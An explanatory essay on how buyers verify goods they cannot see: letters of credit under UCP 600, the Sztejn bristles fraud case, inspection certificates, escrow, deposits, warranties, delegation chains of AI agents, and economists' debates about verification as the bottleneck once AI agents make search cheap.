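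## What can stand in for seeing the goods, and what it costs

A letter of credit lets a bank pay for goods it never sees. Before anything ships, the buyer and seller agree on the documents that will release the money. This spares the banks most of the work of a disputed card payment, where they have to find out afterwards what the buyer ordered and received. Letters of credit have let strangers on different continents trade for well over a century.

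### Paying against documents

Suppose the retailer in Chicago orders its next floor tiles, for $60,000, from a factory in Vietnam it has never dealt with. The retailer doesn't want to pay before the tiles are on a ship, and the factory doesn't want to ship them on a stranger's promise to pay. So the retailer asks its bank for a letter of credit, an irrevocable promise to pay the factory if it presents certain documents by a certain date. The documents might be an invoice, an insurance document and a sea bill of lading, which gives its holder a right to the goods. The factory loads the tiles, gets the bill of lading from the shipping line and presents the documents. If they meet the terms of the letter of credit, the bank pays. The retailer then repays the bank, receives the bill of lading and uses it to claim the tiles at the port.

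*Tender of Fraudulent Documents* (1965), a law article, explains why paying against documents suits the seller, the buyer and the bank. The seller knows it will be paid as soon as it hands over the documents, the buyer pays only in exchange for a right to the goods, and the bank holds the documents as security for its advance.

Most letters of credit follow the International Chamber of Commerce's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), which traders call UCP 600. (It is unrelated to Google's UCP, a standard for shopping agents.) Article 5 states that banks "deal with documents and not with goods". Article 14 gives the bank up to five banking days to decide from the documents alone whether they appear to comply. Under article 34, the bank isn't responsible if a document is forged or the goods don't exist. So if the factory sends broken tiles with documents that appear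 to comply, the bank pays and the retailer has to repay it.

That is harsh on the retailer, but a bank clerk can check an invoice, not the quality of a tile. If a bank acted on every complaint about quality, it also couldn't promise to pay the factory.

The retailer can fill part of the gap by adding an inspection certificate to the list of documents. An inspection company then sends someone to the factory before the tiles leave. According to HandyBulk's *Bills of Lading and Banks’ Duties Under Documentary Credits*, the bank considers the cargo's condition only if the letter of credit requires a document that reports on it. If the letter says that the tiles must be frost-proof but names no document to show it, the bank must disregard that requirement under article 14.

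How well an inspection certificate protects the buyer depends heavily on the wording of the letter of credit. If the letter asks for a certificate from an "independent" inspector, article 3 lets anyone except the seller issue it, including the seller's relatives. If it asks for an inspection certificate without specifying the contents, the bank will accept almost any document that appears to serve the purpose. In one case from the early 1960s, a seller presented a "certificate of inspection" for a cargo of seaweed which stated that it covered only the weight, not the description of the goods or the contents of the packages. The bank noticed, but still paid after the seller promised to cover the bank's losses. A careful buyer therefore names the inspection company and lists the tests in the letter.

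Even a good inspector opens only some of the boxes. If 10% of the boxes contain broken tiles and the inspector opens 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad box is about 88%. If 2% are bad, the chance falls to about 33%. The inspector should also watch the workers load and seal the container, because otherwise the factory could swap the tiles after the inspection.

### Fifty cases of bristles

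In January 1941, Chester Sztejn and a partner agreed to buy bristles from Transea Traders, a company in Lucknow, India. Their letter of credit required only an invoice and a bill of lading. Transea put fifty cases on a steamship and obtained documents that described the contents as bristles. According to Sztejn's complaint, the cases held "cowhair, other worthless material and rubbish".

In *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (New York Supreme Court, 1941), the buyer, Sztejn, asked the court to stop payment to the seller, Transea. The bank collecting the money for Transea asked the court to dismiss the case, and Justice Shientag refused. He had to assume at that stage that the complaint was true, so the decision doesn't establish what Transea shipped. He accepted that a bank shouldn't get involved when a buyer complains about quality, but held that a seller who deliberately ships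 none of the goods can't rely on that rule if the bank learns of the fraud before it pays.

This exception helps few buyers. Most buyers who are sent rubbish discover it when they open the cases, often weeks after the bank has paid, and the law protects a bank that paid with reasonable diligence. The exception also fails against a holder in due course, which here means a bank that bought the seller's demand for payment in good faith.

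An inspector who opened the cases in India would have found the cowhair, so Sztejn's experience is a good argument for requiring an inspection certificate. But a seller who would ship cowhair as bristles might also forge the certificate, and a convincing forgery would release the money just as a genuine certificate would.

Lawyers have disagreed about how far the fraud exception should go. Ellinger (1962) argued in a case note that bankers should ignore any fraud that goes beyond the terms of the letter of credit. He wanted to keep letters of credit independent of disputes about the sale. A buyer who regrets the price can easily allege fraud, and if an allegation were enough to delay payment, sellers would stop trusting the bank's promise. American law has kept an exception for serious fraud, which seems right, since refusing to pay for fifty cases of rubbish does little harm to honest trade.

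### Software that reads the papers

Checking documents against a letter of credit is a reading task, and current AI models can read a full set in seconds. They also suit the rules better than older software did, because article 14 lets details differ between documents as long as they don't conflict. An inspection certificate for "ceramic tiles" can therefore match an invoice for "glazed ceramic floor tiles, 60 × 60 cm". A program that compares the words would flag the difference, while a language model can judge whether it matters. Banks can use such models to clear routine documents faster, and sellers can use them to catch mistakes before presenting their documents. No bank appears to have published error rates for this in 2026.

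The five banking days allowed for checking also give the buyer time to discover a fraud and warn the bank. If faster checking lets the bank pay within five minutes, a warning on the second day comes too late.

Article 14 limits the bank to the documents, but the retailer's own agent can use that time to check them against other sources. It can find out whether the ship was in port on the date in the bill of lading, and ask the inspection company whether it issued the certificate. If the company replies that it never sent anyone to the factory, the retailer has real evidence of fraud to show the bank before it pays.

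Electronic bills of lading address problems with paper bills, which can arrive after the ship, be forged, or be used to try to sell the same cargo twice. An electronic bill moves in seconds, and a properly designed system allows only one holder at a time. Since 2023, British law has given electronic bills the same effect as paper ones, and the banking rules have gradually come to accommodate them, as HandyBulk's *Bills of Lading and UCP 600* describes. Nine large container lines promised in 2023 to stop using paper bills by 2030, so paper will probably remain in use for some years. An electronic bill can still misdescribe the cargo, because when the factory closes the container itself, the shipping line only repeats the factory's description of the contents. If Transea's paper bill for cowhair labelled as bristles had been electronic, it would have been just as wrong.

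### Five ways to promise money instead

Letters of credit are too expensive and slow for a $1,200 cargo bicycle. The buyer in Brooklyn has cheaper options, most of which replace seeing the goods with a promise about who pays if they are bad. These options compare as follows for the bicycle.

| Arrangement | What it does | Who still has to observe something | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Holds her money until an agreed event | Whoever confirms the event | A fee, typically a few per cent |
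| Mutual deposits | Costs both sides money if she never confirms | The buyer, whose word nobody checks | Thousands of dollars tied up for days |
| Insurance | Pays for accidental damage on the way | The insurer's adjuster, mostly from records | A premium, and any part of the loss the policy leaves to her |
| Warranty | Makes the seller pay for a hidden defect | A mechanic, once the defect shows | Repairs or a refund |
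| Free returns | Lets her undo the sale | The buyer, at home | Carriage both ways |

Insurance is the narrowest of these substitutes. It covers damage in transit, but usually not a crack that was there before pickup. An insurer who suspects an old crack will want the condition report made at pickup, so insurance works best alongside good records. Insurance is routine in foreign trade. If a letter of credit calls for an insurance document but doesn't set an amount, UCP 600 requires coverage of at least 110% of the value of the goods, including insurance and freight.

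A warranty can compensate the buyer, and a seller's willingness to offer one is also evidence that the goods are sound. Suppose the buyer asks the seller to promise a full refund and $150 for return shipping if a mechanic finds a crack within a month. The promise would cost the owner of a sound bicycle almost nothing, but the owner of a cracked one would probably get it back and lose the $150, so he has a reason to refuse. A buyer's agent could easily ask every seller for this promise and prefer those who agree. A refusal is weaker evidence, since some honest owners don't want a month of uncertainty. The buyer may also be unable to collect from a private seller who has moved house.

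Free returns work on the same principle but don't require anyone to prove a defect. If 8% of bicycles come back and each return costs a shop $300, the shop has to add $24 to the price of every bicycle. A private seller with one bicycle can't spread the cost this way.

### Why deposits work for files

Mutual deposits appeal to programmers because they seem to need no trusted third party. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a blockchain program that handles such deposits for physical goods. For the $1,200 bicycle, the seller would deposit $2,400. The buyer would also put in $2,400, made up of the price and a $1,200 deposit. The seller would then deliver the bicycle. Once the buyer confirms that she has it, she can withdraw $1,200 and he can withdraw $3,600. If she never confirms, neither gets anything.

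If the bicycle is sound, the buyer gains $1,200 by confirming, so she has a good reason to be honest. But she gains the same $1,200 by confirming if the frame is cracked or the box is empty. She can punish a dishonest seller only by giving up her own money, so a seller who expects her to take the $1,200 instead can send her something worthless. A dishonest buyer can also threaten to withhold confirmation. With a good bicycle in her hall, she could demand $200 to confirm, knowing that the seller stands to lose $3,600 if she doesn't.

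The researchers used a proof checker to show that the program pays out correctly if both sides follow the steps to the end. This guards against programming errors but not against a buyer or seller who cheats. An AI agent might make the buyer's threat more believable, since she could instruct it in advance never to confirm a bad delivery, but the agent would still have to find out whether the delivery was bad.

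The program can check a digital file by itself. In *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018), the buyer and seller each put down a deposit, and the buyer adds the payment. The seller then sends a key that unlocks the file. If the buyer complains, the program compares the file with a known hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. The buyer gets her deposit back if the complaint is right, and the seller gets his back if it is wrong. Neither side can gain by lying about whether the file matches.

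Somebody still has to supply the right hash. A seller could provide the hash of a worthless file and then deliver that file. The method works best when a film studio or software company publishes the hash.

A bicycle has no hash for the program to check, so the program needs a witness to examine it and report the result. If both sides accept a mechanic as the witness, the deposits become far more useful, because the program can pay according to the mechanic's report. But the seller can try to bribe the mechanic. In the earlier example, the cracked bicycle is worth $400 to the seller and sells for $1,200, so he could offer up to $800 for a false report. If buyers expose half of all false reports, the mechanic would need to have more than $1,600 at stake, in a deposit or in future business, for honesty to be more profitable than taking that bribe. An established repair shop has that much to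 lose, but a stranger hired for $25 probably doesn't.

### Chains of witnesses

An agent will often hire the witness through an intermediary. For example, the buyer's agent might use a logistics company whose software books the mechanic in Buffalo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal written at Google DeepMind, sets out how responsibility could work in such a chain. It covers agents that delegate to people as well as to other agents.

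There are at least four ways to verify a finished task. The person or agent that ordered the work can examine the result, or a trusted third party can. A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly on a given input. Several agents can also each give a verdict, with a reward for those who agree with the majority.

Only examination by the buyer or a third party works well for checking the bicycle. A cryptographic proof could show that software processed a photograph correctly, but not that the photograph shows the right bicycle. Majority voting may even be harmful if the voters haven't seen the frame. Since most bicycles are sound, each voter's safest choice is to report that this one is too, and they would all collect the reward without providing any information.

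Tomašev and colleagues combine escrow payment with a deposit from the worker. The contract treats the task as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents does. This would clearly improve on errand sites where the person who owes the money also judges the work. But the panel would usually have to judge the bicycle from photographs, and a crack under the paint may not show until the challenge period is over, when the only penalty left is damage to the worker's reputation.

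If the mechanic misses the crack, the buyer claims against the logistics company under their contract, and the company claims against the mechanic under a separate one. The company can't avoid the buyer's claim by blaming the mechanic. It also has to pass on his signed report and show that it checked his work. The signature identifies who vouched for the frame, which helps in a dispute unless an impostor sent the report, as the Worcester crab thieves sent the carrier's forms.

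In a long chain, the buyer can't be expected to investigate a subcontractor's subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. Taking responsibility is worth something only if a company or an insurer backs the agent. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against adding people who have no real control merely to absorb the blame, which is much the position of a worker who collects a stranger's parcel for $40.

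### When an inspection pays

All these arrangements cost money, so the buyer needs a way to decide whether to send the mechanic. Let *p* be the chance that the bicycle has a serious defect, *d* the chance that the inspection finds it, *L* the loss she avoids by learning of it before paying, and *c* the cost of the inspection.

Without an inspection, her expected loss is *pL*. With one, she still suffers the loss when the mechanic misses the defect, so her expected cost is (1 − *d*)*pL* + *c*. The inspection is worthwhile when the saving exceeds its cost:

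*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If 10% of such bicycles have a serious defect and a mechanic's $60 inspection catches 80% of those defects, the inspection is worth paying for when catching a defect would save the buyer more than $750.

In the earlier example, a cracked bicycle was still worth $600 to the buyer, so she would lose $600 of her $1,200. The mechanic would save her $48 on average, which is less than his $60 fee, so she should skip the inspection unless she thinks more than one bicycle in eight is cracked. If she would throw a cracked frame away, she would lose the full $1,200. The average saving would then rise to $96, and she should send the mechanic. A broken fork can also put her in hospital, so she should probably send him even if a cracked bicycle would still be worth $600 to her.

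The rule leaves out false alarms. If the mechanic wrongly rejects 5% of sound bicycles, and each is worth $200 more to her than its price, those errors cost her an average of $9 per inspection. That raises the threshold from $750 to about $860. The rule also leaves out the effect on sellers, who have less reason to lie when they expect an inspection.

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how changes in technology and crime would affect the decision.

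| Inspection | *p* | *d* | *c* | Pays when *L* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic whom the buyer finds herself | 10% | 80% | $60 | $750 |
| Mechanic whom her agent finds and books | 10% | 80% | $40 | $500 |
| Photograph by a stranger | 10% | 30% | $25 | $833 |
| Robot with a camera and a remote operator | 10% | 50% | $15 | $300 |
| Mechanic, when fraud is common | 20% | 80% | $60 | $375 |
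| Photograph, when fraud is common | 20% | 10% | $25 | $1,250 |
| Mechanic, for a bicycle with a good service record | 3% | 80% | $60 | $2,500 |

If part of the $60 is for the time she spends finding and booking a mechanic, an agent that does this for her makes the inspection worthwhile when the loss would be $600. Better software can so create more work for mechanics. The stranger's photograph costs less than the inspection but is worse value because it misses so much.

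Fraud raises *p*, which makes inspection more valuable, but fraudsters learn to fool the cheaper checks, which lowers *d*. With these numbers, more fraud makes a mechanic more worthwhile and a photograph less so. Good records make inspection less valuable, because a reliable service history lowers the chance of a defect, and a condition report from the seller's door can lower *L* by making it easier to recover money afterwards. Free returns lower *L* even more. If she can send a bad bicycle back for $150, an inspection in Buffalo saves her only $12 on average.

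*L* also depends on who is deciding. If the agent's provider chooses whether to pay for inspections but bears none of the loss from a bad bicycle, its own *L* is close to zero, and it will never want to pay for an inspection.

### The other four days

Buying this way also takes time. Suppose the bicycle takes ten days from the start of the search to the buyer's decision to keep it, and search and bargaining take up six of them. Even if an agent with a better negotiating model cut those six days to nothing, the other four would remain, so the purchase would be at most 2.5 times faster.

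Once the six days are gone, the purchase takes four days, so saving another day makes a bigger difference. Cutting a day from collection or transport makes a ten-day purchase 11% faster and a four-day purchase 33% faster. If the carrier and the mechanic together saved two of the last four days, the purchase would take two days instead of ten.

The limit applies to a single purchase. An agent can run twenty purchases at once, which would exhaust a person, so total trade could grow by much more than 2.5 times. But all twenty sellers would then need a carrier, and orders may end up waiting at the depot instead of in the buyer's inbox.

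### What becomes scarce

Economists broadly agree that AI agents will make searching and bargaining cheap, but they disagree about what will limit trade after that, and for how long.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, are the most optimistic about agents lowering transaction costs. They start from Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using markets, such as learning prices, negotiating and monitoring compliance, shape how people organise business. Agents can do much of this work for very little money. If a sink broke, an agent could diagnose the fault, find the parts and book a plumber, but a person would still do the repair. People would also attempt purchases that are too much trouble today.

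Shahidi and colleagues don't assume that everyone will be better off, and they leave the overall effect to future evidence. Messages that take little effort to send can flood sellers with offers, as AI-written applications already flood employers. They also expect platforms to add charges or limits to deter fake listings and other fraud. Their case is weaker where nobody has recorded the relevant fact. They suggest that agents can help in used-car markets by cross-checking many sources, which could expose a false mileage reading but not a crack that no source mentions.

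Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that verification is the scarce input. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. As the gap between the two costs widens, agents produce more work than people can afford to check. Firms will be tempted to use that work unchecked, especially if someone else bears the losses. Catalini and colleagues expect successful companies to sell insured outcomes, because almost anyone will be able to supply the agent.

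Their account fits freight well, because an agent can quote a price in seconds but needs an independent source to confirm that the right driver is at the dock. It fits standard goods less well. A scale can weigh a parcel and a phone can report its battery's condition for almost nothing, so the cost of checking a physical fact doesn't always depend on human time. They accept that better monitoring tools can lower this cost, but warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence when both have the same blind spots. A phone call to the carrier's main number avoids that problem, even if an AI agent makes the call.

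A third group of economists studies how tasks depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on a model named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, in which the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the tasks. If each of a purchase's four steps goes right 90% of the time, all four go right about 66% of the time. Making the inspection perfect would raise that by about seven percentage points, or by nine if agents had already perfected search and bargaining. Automation can therefore raise the value of the remaining work, and Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise with it. In freight, employees who no longer type quotes have more time to question a carrier that looks suspicious.

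*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that automating a step saves more if AI can also do the steps next to it. Search, bargaining, ordering and payment can follow one another with no human step in between, which helps explain why companies automated them together. A robot that only photographs the bicycle at the seller's door saves much less if a person has to be there anyway to load the van.

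Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. In a simple version of their model, total output *Y* depends on the output *Yᵢ* of each task:

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The number σ measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, *Y* cannot exceed the output of any one task, even if the output of all the others is infinite. When σ is one half, the formula reproduces the ten-day purchase. A buyer who only searched would complete a sixth of a search per day, and one who did only the other steps would complete a quarter of them per day. The formula combines these rates into a tenth of a purchase per day, and infinitely fast search would raise that only to a quarter.

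By the same reasoning, AI's effect on national income is limited. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports an illustration by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that the large gains come only after machines take over the vast majority of these weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's preliminary simulations, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060.

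Those dates depend heavily on past data, and AI has recently advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Still, the economists who stress bottlenecks have the stronger case for physical trade over the next few years, because better AI reasoning doesn't make a van drive faster from Buffalo to Brooklyn. Pascual Restrepo, whose work Catalini and colleagues summarise and dispute, expects machines eventually to perform every task that holds back growth. If he is right, inspection and transport are temporary limits too.

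They are less useful for predicting which bottleneck will matter most, but the mechanic's fee would be a useful clue. If agents make bicycles easier to find and more people want them checked, the fee should rise above $60 unless more mechanics take up the work. If cameras, service records and return policies improve faster than demand for inspections grows, the fee should fall, and most buyers won't need a mechanic.
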